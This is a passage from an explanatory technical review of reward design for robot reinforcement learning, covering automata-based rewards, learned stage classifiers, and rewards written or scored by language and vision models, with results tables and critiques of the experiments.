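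Each final policy was tested in 30 trials, with the plates and ketchup in new positions each time. The filter clearly raised the success rate, partly because a robot that avoided violations could explore longer before its episode ended. The general facts helped more with serving than with cooking, because serving involves choices and its automaton therefore had more impossible branches to remove, while cooking is mostly a fixed sequence.

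For comparison, the researchers trained policies by imitation, using 200 demonstrations for each robot. Behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated action in each situation, failed at both tasks. GAIL, a more elaborate method, failed at cooking and only occasionally succeeded at serving. Its movements resembled the demonstrations but weren't accurate enough to satisfy the formula.

That comparison favours the automaton, because the experiment defined success as positive robustness, which is close to what the automaton's reward trains for, and ran the imitation methods with default settings. The results show that the automaton's reward can train a robot on a long, ordered task. The experiment didn't include a hand-shaped reward, so it doesn't show whether the automaton's reward works better than a carefully staged one.

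The automaton made training problems easier to find. At regular intervals, the researchers started the robot in each automaton state and measured how often it reached the next one. Moving to a given position was easiest to learn. Operating the grill switch took longer because the reward changed only when the switch flipped, so nothing guided the robot towards it. Adding ketchup took longest and had a lower final success rate than the other steps. An engineer can use these measurements to give the robot more practice at the stage it struggles with.

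### How automata grow

The cooking automaton had 22 nodes and 43 edges, although the recipe has only about eight steps. Many of these steps contain smaller ones. For example, picking up a sausage means reaching it with an open gripper and then closing the gripper. The serving automaton had eight nodes and 22 edges. Li and colleagues considered these sizes manageable but warned that an automaton can grow rapidly as its formula becomes more complex, which also complicates the reward and may harm learning.

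As sub-goals are added, an automaton grows fastest when they can be completed in any order. Eight sub-goals require nine states if the order is fixed and 256 if it isn't. Li and colleagues suggest using several small automata instead of one large one. Eight two-state automata would record the same progress with 16 states in total, but the policy would need eight extra inputs.

### Longer specifications: SPECTRL and DiRL

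*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) introduced SPECTRL, a tool that builds both the memory and the stage rewards. Its language has four constructions: achieve a condition, keep a condition true throughout, do one task after another, and do either of two tasks. A user might specify that a robot must reach *q* and then *p* while avoiding an obstacle and keeping some fuel. SPECTRL compiles this into an automaton that also stores numbers, such as the smallest clearance from the obstacle so far.

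A finished attempt earns the lowest of its stored margins. An unfinished one earns

$$R = \alpha + 2C_u(d-D) + C_\ell$$

where α is the closest the robot came to leaving its last stage, *d* is the number of transitions it has completed and *D* is the number needed to finish. (If there are several routes through the automaton, both count the longest.) *C*<sub>*u*</sub> is an upper limit on the size of α, and *C*<sub>ℓ</sub> is a lower limit on the reward for a finished attempt.

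Suppose *D* is 3, *C*<sub>*u*</sub> is 10 and *C*<sub>ℓ</sub> is −10. The rewards then fall into these ranges:

| Transitions completed | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −80 to −60 |
| 1 | −60 to −40 |
| 2 | −40 to −20 |
| 3 | Above −10 |

The *ManiSkill* designers applied by hand this rule that a later stage never earns less than an earlier one. Here the software calculates the constants from two limits, so adding a stage doesn't require revising the others.

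Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL on a simulated point robot with seven specifications, which ranged from reaching one place to visiting five in order. At least four of the five runs on each specification reached a success rate close to 100%. A version without the stage rewards did badly on long sequences because the algorithm got no useful feedback until a policy happened to complete the whole sequence. The learning curves leave out the best and worst of the five runs, so the results look steadier than they were.

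Policies trained with plain robustness as the reward did about as well as SPECTRL on some of the shorter specifications, at least in some runs, but poorly when the robot had to visit three or more places in order. In one such task, the robot starts at (5, 0), goes to (5, 10), returns to (5, 0) and continues to (10, 0). It has to go up from (5, 0) the first time and right the second, so its position alone doesn't determine which way it should go.

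SPECTRL's policies received the automaton's state and the robustness policies didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of memory. In the earlier arm experiments with robustness rewards, the policy had separate settings for each time step, which partly made up for the missing memory. The robustness policies here had no such substitute. The test is better evidence that long ordered tasks need memory than that robustness is a poor reward for them.

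SPECTRL calculates its reward from the whole attempt, and Jothimurugan and colleagues trained with a random search algorithm that needs only a total score. According to *DistSPECTRL* (2022), which extends it to several robots, it isn't obvious how to use SPECTRL with common algorithms such as PPO.

SPECTRL performed worse than DiRL in a later comparison. DiRL, introduced by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, keeps SPECTRL's language but trains a separate policy for each edge of a graph of sub-goals. It then looks for the route through the graph with the highest estimated chance of success. For example, a route whose two edges have success rates of 90% and 90% (81% overall) is better than one with rates of 99% and 50% (about 50% overall), even though the second route begins with the easier step.

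DiRL trains a policy for an edge only when the search requires it, and starts each policy from the states where the previous policies finished. A policy for carrying a block is therefore trained on the grips that the picking policy produces. This addresses one way an early stage can harm a later one.

In a simulated building with 16 rooms, the researchers tried five specifications of increasing length. DiRL learned all of them. None of the other methods, including SPECTRL, plain robustness and two learners based on reward machines, got beyond the second. The number of steps DiRL needed rose roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. The same pattern appeared, with the other methods ineffective, when a simulated arm had to approach a block, grip it, lift it and take it to a target.

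In the best case for a staged task, each new stage adds a fixed amount of training. DiRL comes close to this by restarting from any state the robot has visited. A physical robot would have to run the policies for the earlier stages to reach the start of a later one, so practising late stages would take longer.

DiRL's graph also stays small, with at most one more node than the specification has operators. This is partly because its language has no operator for completing sub-goals in any order. To allow visits to six places in any order, the user would have to spell out the alternatives, and there are 720 possible orders, so the specification itself would grow.

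### Ranking requirements instead of weighting them

Some requirements differ in importance but don't have to be met in a particular order. A robot carrying a full cup to a shelf must not hit anything, should reach the shelf, and should preferably keep the cup level. To combine these in a weighted sum, the engineer has to decide how much tilt is acceptable for a given amount of progress. The engineer can instead rank them as safety, target and comfort requirements, in that order, and let each one contribute to the reward only to the extent that the more important ones are met.

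With scores from 0 to 1 for safety *S*, target *T* and comfort *C*, the potential is

$$\Phi = S + ST + STC$$

Suppose the cup is halfway to the shelf, so *T* is 0.5. If it is safe and level, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Tilting it lowers the potential to 1.5, and a collision lowers it to 0. Tilt makes little difference near the start, where *T* is small, but the weights on comfort increase automatically as the cup gets closer to the shelf.

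The robot receives the change in this potential plus a sparse reward for being at the target. The potential alone wouldn't guarantee the ranking, since a level cup halfway to the shelf scores the same as a tilted cup on the shelf. But the sparse reward still determines the best policy, because potential-based shaping doesn't change it as long as the potential is handled correctly when an episode ends.

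Rewards built from ranked requirements have done about as well as hand-designed rewards on eight simulated balancing, landing, walking and driving tasks. Policies trained with them met the safety and target requirements more often on four of the tasks and less often on the other four. The differences were biggest for a two-legged walker crossing rough ground and for a humanoid. The walker succeeded in 85% of episodes when trained with the ranked reward and 29% with the hand-designed one, while the humanoid succeeded in 74% with the ranked reward and 99% with the hand-designed one. None of the tasks involved moving objects with an arm.

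Two simpler rewards were less reliable than ranking the requirements. A reward based on the robustness of all the requirements together did worse on every task and never reached the target on five of them. An equally weighted sum did as well as ranking on the two easiest tasks, but succeeded in only 3% of episodes on rough ground and in none with the humanoid.

### The work left for the engineer

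For the six-stage drawer task, a hand-designed reward needed at least ten weights, six thresholds and five constants to keep the stages in order. A reward machine that calculates its own shaping would remove the weights and constants but still need the thresholds to detect when each stage is complete. If it also gives guidance within stages, the designer has to write a numerical measure of progress for each condition. The grill switch is an example of a condition without such a measure.

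The program also has to detect these conditions, and on a physical robot a detection error can have lasting effects. Camacho and colleagues' machine recalculated its state from the current detector readings at every step, so it could recover from an error at the next step. A machine that records whether the robot has looked in a drawer can't recover this way, because its state depends on past readings. If a detector registers a look that didn't happen, the machine will reward the robot for shutting a drawer it hasn't inspected.

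Manganaris and colleagues report that some newer methods allow for uncertain detectors. They also say that reward machines have been used more with deep learning on continuous robot tasks than earlier automaton methods have, and that researchers have extended reward-machine shaping to richer kinds of automata for manipulation and walking. Complex specifications are still hard to learn from because rewards become sparser as the specification grows.

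A robot can also satisfy a specification in a way that nobody wanted. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station and, with no other objective, can meet this requirement by never leaving. An automaton that follows the formula would reward this behaviour, so the engineer has to notice that the formula is incomplete. They expect correct specifications to become harder to write as robots move into settings that are difficult to model.

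Software can also do part of this work. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, built both the reward machine and its detectors from videos of people completing simulated block tasks. They assumed that demonstrations pass through sub-goals more often than other states, so their program converts each frame into a list of numbers, looks for clusters of similar frames, and makes each cluster a machine state.

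Stacking three blocks in a fixed order took one demonstration, while placing three blocks in any order took six, one for each possible order. The engineer still had to choose how similar a camera image must be to a sub-goal to count as a match. If the threshold is too loose, one image can match two sub-goals, and the machine's current state is ambiguous.

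## Rewards learned from data or written by language models

An automaton can supply the order of the sub-goals and the constants that make later stages earn more reward than earlier ones, but a person still has to write the measure of progress within each stage. Alternatively, a program can learn this measure from successful and failed attempts, or a language model can write it as code. Some newer systems have a model score video of the robot instead of writing code.

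### One classifier per stage

DrS (dense reward learning from stages), a method by Mu, Liu and Su, trains small neural networks as classifiers. They output a high number for states that resemble those from good attempts and a low number for states that resemble those from bad ones.

Whether a classifier can be reused as a reward depends on which examples count as "good" and "bad". GAIL, the imitation method that mostly failed at cooking and serving hot dogs, trains a classifier to tell the robot's attempts from demonstrations. As the robot improves, its attempts become nearly identical to the demonstrations, until the classifier gives both a probability of one half and is useless for training another robot. DrS compares successes with failures, which stay different however good the policy gets.

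For a task with several stages, the engineer writes a stage indicator for each one. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The robot makes some attempts, and the program labels each with the furthest stage it reached.
2. The classifier for stage *k* learns to tell attempts that got beyond stage *k* from attempts that didn't.
3. The policy trains on the reward

$$R(s') = k + \tfrac{1}{3}\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big)$$

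where *k* is the stage of the new state *s′* and *D*<sub>*k*</sub> is the output of that stage's classifier. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the reward in stage *k* always stays within a third of *k*. With the gripper far from the door handle and a classifier output of −1, the reward is −0.25. Near the handle, with an output of 1, it is 0.25. Once the robot grasps the handle it enters stage 1, where even an output of −1 gives 0.75. Later stages therefore earn more than earlier ones whatever the classifiers have learned, and nobody has to calculate the constants.

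Once the robot can do the task with the training objects, the program freezes the classifiers and uses them to train new policies on new objects. Reusing a reward can work where reusing a policy wouldn't. Mu, Liu and Su learned a reward in a small grid world with two gates, then moved the gates. A policy trained on the old map would have sent the agent to the wrong places. The reward favoured moving towards the goal's side of the map, and through a gate whenever one was in view, so a new agent could learn from it on the new map.

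### DrS on new objects

The main experiments used three families of tasks from ManiSkill, with five random seeds for each reward:

| Task family | Stage indicators | Learned on | Reused on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Object grasped; object at the goal; robot and object still | 74 objects | About 1,600 objects |
| Turn a faucet | Handle moving; handle at the target angle | 10 faucets | 50 faucets |
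| Open a cabinet door | Handle grasped; door open enough; door still | 4 doors | 6 doors |

Mu, Liu and Su report that the learned rewards did about as well as the hand-written ones on the first two task families. They don't claim this for the cabinet door task, their example of how laborious hand design is, so the hand-written reward probably did better there.

In all three families, the learned reward beat a simpler one that equals *k* throughout stage *k* and so gives no guidance within a stage. The simpler reward had limited success before training ended. Two earlier methods of learning a reward, VICE-RAQ and ORIL, never succeeded. VICE-RAQ separates finished states from all others, and probably failed because nearly everything the robot does early in training looks equally unfinished. ORIL learns from a fixed set of recordings, and the robot soon found states outside that set that the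 classifier wrongly scored highly.

The stage indicators needed little tuning. In the pick-and-place tasks, an object originally counted as at the goal if it was within 2.5 cm, and relaxing this to 5 or 10 cm made little difference. The number of stages mattered more. With two stages instead of three, policies learned more slowly, and with one stage the reward couldn't train a policy on new objects.

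### What the seven lines leave out

For the cabinet door task, DrS reports seven lines of code and one hyperparameter, in place of the long hand-written reward. The count is accurate, but it excludes two things the benchmark already had: the grasp-checking function that the seven lines call, and the test for an open door, which comes from the benchmark's definition of success. A team starting a new task would have to write both.

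The demonstrations are a bigger omission. DrS started with 200 of them for the cabinet doors, about 50 per training door, and 100 for each of the other families. They came from a robot already trained to do the task with reinforcement learning, so a working reward already existed. The paper doesn't identify that reward, but it was most likely the hand-written one that comes with the benchmark, since rewarding only completed stages had limited success. If so, the process still includes the month spent designing that reward.

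Demonstrations are optional in principle, and a person could record them by steering the robot. But without any, the classifier for a stage has no positive examples until the robot gets past that stage by chance, which is the difficulty that shaped rewards are meant to solve. All three families had demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how well stage indicators alone would work.

Learning the reward also takes a full training run on the first set of objects, which is worthwhile for 1,600 new objects but may not be for six doors.

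The seven lines do improve on the hand-written ManiSkill2 reward in one respect. If the door is open enough, they count the grasping stage as complete even if the robot has let go of the handle, so the robot stays in the final stage. The ManiSkill2 reward penalises letting go.

### Text2Reward and Eureka

By 2023, language models could write working reward code from a description of the task. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position", a Python summary of the simulator's objects and measurements, and a list of useful functions. Running the resulting code and returning any error messages to GPT-4 reduced the share of faulty code from 10% to almost none. A robot then trained on the reward, a person watched a video of the robot and described what was wrong, and GPT-4 revised the code.

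On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, GPT-4's rewards trained policies about as well as expert-written ones, or better. If anything, the test favored the expert-written rewards, because Xie and colleagues tuned the training algorithm's settings for them and kept those settings for GPT-4's. For the cabinet door, GPT-4's code left out the final stage of steadying the door, and the robot learned faster without it.

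However, GPT-4 generally wrote better rewards when the prompt included an expert-written reward for a similar task. It then usually divided the task into stages, as the expert had. Without an example, it tended to add all the terms together. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of human feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started with an example, but helped much less when it hadn't.

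Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, designs rewards without a person in the loop. A language model proposes several rewards, the program trains a policy on each and picks the best reward, and the model revises it using statistics on each of its terms. Lee and colleagues credit this approach with matching or beating expert rewards on standard walking and manipulation tasks, but they object that the statistics don't show what the robot did, for example whether a humanoid pushed a package to its destination or threw it.

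### The Reward Design Agent

The Reward Design Agent adds the step that human engineers rely on, which is watching the robot. Lee and colleagues built it around GPT-5, which can interpret images as well as write code. The agent first divides the written instruction into sub-goals and writes several candidate rewards. It then goes through five rounds of the following:

1. Train a policy on each candidate.
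2. Record three attempts by each policy.
3. Score every sub-goal in every attempt as 0, 0.5 or 1, using 20 video frames and the logged reward terms, and explain the score.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest average score.
5. Reword a sub-goal if its description was too vague, and write new candidates that address the failures.

The hardest tabletop task was plugging in a charger, which has to end up within 5 mm of its final position. One of the agent's policies grasped the charger, carried it to the socket and hovered there. The agent concluded that the reward levelled off too early. Its initial code rewarded closeness with 2*e*<sup>−*d*/0.05</sup>, where *d* is the remaining distance in metres, so moving from 1 cm to 5 mm increased the reward by only 0.17 per step. The agent added a term of 2*e*<sup>−*d*/0.01</sup>, which rises by 0.48 over the same 5 mm if the charger is properly aligned.

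An engineer might have made the same correction. The agent, rather than an engineer, chooses the numbers in the reward, but it uses no fewer than an engineer would. GPT-5 chose eight weights and six distance and angle scales for the initial charger reward, and the first reward for delivering a package has 12 weights.

Lee and colleagues compared the agent with Eureka, also running on GPT-5, with the human-written dense rewards that came with each benchmark, and with a sparse reward. They used 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks from HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid has to move objects or open a door. Besides success, they measured alignment, meaning how well the behaviour in a video matched the written instruction, as rated by GPT-4.1:

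| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The paper's text gives the human dense reward a success rate of 0.08 on HumanoidBench, but its chart gives 0.05. The chart's figure matches the average of the individual task results, which are 0.20 for pushing and zero for the other three tasks.

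Those individual results also show where the averages come from. On six of the ManiSkill tasks, the agent, Eureka and the human reward all scored at least 0.93. These are the success rates for the other ten tasks:

| Task | Agent | Eureka | Human dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a cube | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Insert a peg | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Roll a ball | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
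| Pull a cube with a tool | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Plug in a charger | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid: push an object | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Humanoid: deliver a package | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid: open a door and go through | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid: basketball | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The agent's lead over Eureka on ManiSkill comes from the charger task. Without it, Eureka would lead 0.95 to 0.92. Each task had only three seeds, so a score of 0.67 probably means two runs succeeded and one failed. One more failed run would lower the agent's ManiSkill average by nearly 0.03, about the size of its lead.

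Both automated methods beat the human rewards by a larger margin, but most of that margin comes from a few tasks. The human rewards worked perfectly or nearly perfectly on half of the ManiSkill tasks, and the one for cube stacking beat the agent's. They did badly on the peg, ball and charger tasks and on almost all the humanoid tasks.

The human rewards were also at a disadvantage. For each ManiSkill task, the agent tried 20 candidate rewards and kept the one that worked best with the experiment's training algorithm. The human rewards were already written, and nobody retuned them for that algorithm, although Booth and colleagues' grid-world study suggests that such retuning can matter a lot. An engineer allowed 20 training runs might have fixed some of the failures.

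### Why the two suites don't isolate task length

Lee and colleagues describe the ManiSkill tasks as short and the HumanoidBench tasks as long, and conclude that visual feedback becomes essential as tasks get longer and more complex. Length is only one of many differences:

| | ManiSkill | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Arm on a table | Humanoid with two hands, which can fall over |
| Training steps per candidate | 50 million | 10 million |
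| Simulations in parallel | About 2,000 | 16 |
| Candidates per round | 4 | 8 |
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Instructions | From the benchmark | Written by the researchers |

The human rewards also came from different teams. Longer tasks could explain their fall from 0.74 to 0.05, but so could the difficulty of balancing, training for a fifth as many steps, or less careful design. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to train one robot on tasks with increasing numbers of sub-goals and keep the amount of training per stage the same.

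### Throwing the package

In the package task, the humanoid has to walk to a box, stand behind it and push it to a target. The benchmark counts an attempt as a success if the box's centre comes within 10 cm of the target horizontally, however it got there. Eureka's policies met this test 95% of the time by throwing the box. GPT-4.1 gave them an alignment score of only 0.29.

The agent's early policies had a milder version of the problem, in which the robot succeeded by leaning on the box with its torso. After watching the videos, the agent multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.6 and the right hand 0.1, the robot gets 10% of the reward for moving the box, whereas averaging the scores would have given it 35%. The final policies succeeded every time, with an alignment score of 0.67.

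An engineer could have prevented the throwing by adding a contact requirement to the success test. The agent's contribution was to notice, from the instruction and the video, that the test needed one.

GPT-4.1's judgement needs checking too. In the basketball task, it gave the agent's policies a perfect alignment score of 1.00, although they never scored a basket. Eureka's policies scored in 33% of attempts and got 0.50. By giving full marks to missed layups, GPT-4.1 failed to measure what the instruction asked for. Without basketball, the agent's average alignment on the humanoid tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.60, still above Eureka's 0.46.

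### Catching against throwing

The basketball failure is another case where a later sub-goal reverses an earlier one, because the humanoid has to catch the ball and then throw it at the basket. Lee and colleagues consistently found that rewards for catching discouraged the robot from exploring throws, since letting go of the ball ends the reward for holding it.

Five rounds of rewriting the code didn't solve this. The researchers suggest giving the policy the current sub-goal as an extra input, as a reward machine does, but the reward would still have to make throwing worthwhile.

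### The compute behind a generated reward

A complete search for one ManiSkill task takes five rounds of four candidates, each trained for 50 million steps:

$$5 \times 4 \times 50{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

The original ManiSkill simulator ran 112 steps a second, so a billion steps would take about 103 days. The current version runs thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor, and Lee and colleagues say the whole search takes 20 to 40 hours on one A100. They also report one to two hours per round, but that matches the total only if it is the time per candidate.

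A HumanoidBench search runs five rounds of eight candidates, each for 10 million steps, or 400 million steps in all. It takes 240 to 360 hours, despite having fewer steps than the billion in a ManiSkill search, because its simulator can't run on a graphics processor. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need about 19 months to complete a billion steps, so this kind of search needs a simulator.

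Much of the performance comes from trying more candidates. Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round on the charger and package tasks, and the average success rate was 20% with one, 51% with two, 90% with four and 100% with eight. Adding video analysis of the robot to a version of Eureka that resumed training from its best earlier policy also raised success on the two tasks from 55% to 83% and alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

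For an engineer with a fast simulator, a day or two of computing is a small burden compared with weeks of design. But the 12 tasks didn't include the cabinet door, so we can't directly compare this with the month its reward took. The agent also reads the simulator's code, which already contains the object positions and the success test. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so a newer model might need fewer candidates.

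### RoboReward: a score for the whole attempt

Outside a simulator, reward code can't read exact positions, but a vision-language model can evaluate camera images instead. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models in *RoboReward*. Each model takes the instruction and a video of an attempt, and gives one score at the end, from 1 for no progress to 5 for complete success.

Training the reward models required examples of failure, but public collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes. The researchers therefore turned successes into failures. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to "clean the pot on the stove". This is the reverse of hindsight replay, which turns failures into successes by changing the goal. They also cut videos short, before the robot had finished. Together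 with human-scored attempts from another collection, this gave about 45,000 training examples.

On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger model's score was off by an average of 0.665 points, about the same as being exactly right a third of the time and one point off otherwise. This was the lowest error among 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 mini's was 0.691, and that of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, was 0.906. Accuracy varied with the robot and the scene. On a two-armed robot handling towels, the best model's average error was 1.394. Without the invented failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

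In simulation, more accurate reward models trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then tried two tasks on a physical arm, starting from a pretrained policy that seldom succeeded. They trained it for 6,000 steps with each reward and tested it 20 times:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
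| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly improved on the starting policy. The gap between it and the human judge is less certain, since 10 successes against 15 in 20 trials could easily be chance. The human reward was a simple success signal, so the experiment doesn't show how a hand-designed shaped reward would have done.

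The most damaging errors are high scores for failures. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and to another that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel. If a policy succeeds in five attempts out of 100 and the model gives full marks to 10% of the failures, the robot receives nine or ten false successes, about twice as many as real ones. A reward model has to be most accurate at the beginning of training, when almost every attempt fails.

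### DenseReward: a score at every step

A single score at the end of an attempt doesn't show which part went wrong. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate progress at every time step, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the current camera image, two earlier images and the instruction.

They generated failures in a simulator instead of relabelling successes. A planner carried out each task in five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) while a program introduced errors. The program shifted the grasping point so that the gripper missed the object, switched off collision avoidance, or twisted the arm during the move so that the object fell. The label rises as the robot advances through the phases and falls after an error. Including recordings from other sources, the dataset contained about 27,000 episodes.

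DenseReward's average error was 0.081 on test data from the same sources, compared with 0.230 for the larger RoboReward model. These errors aren't comparable to RoboReward's own figure of 0.665, which is on a five-point scale and covers only the end of each attempt. Comparing 0.081 with 0.230 favours DenseReward, because it learned from labels made by the same rules as the test labels, while RoboReward never trained to score single moments. On recordings of real robots from the DROID collection, DenseReward's error was 0.259, more than three times its overall average.

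In a simple control test, a simulated arm tried 28 small movements at each of 15 steps, returned to where it started and carried out the one with the highest score. The gripper's closest approach to the object averaged 0.229 m with DenseReward, better than the 0.267 m and 0.300 m with the two RoboReward models. But the arm could move at least 5 cm at every step, so even DenseReward's result suggests that the guidance is still rough.

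For training on a physical arm, Fang and colleagues added the score to a penalty of −1 per step, which disappears on the step that completes the task. A robot that stays at a score of 0.9 therefore loses 0.1 per step, and only finishing can earn a positive reward. With the score, success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each policy had ten trials per task, so total successes rose from 10 to 15 out of 20.

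Training with the score took only about 20 attempts for the cups and 10 for the ball, starting from a pretrained policy. As with RoboReward, the researchers didn't test a hand-designed reward on the same tasks. The five phases cover only moving one object from one place to another. Opening a drawer before the grasp and closing it afterwards would need extra phases, and somebody would have to decide how much progress each one represents.
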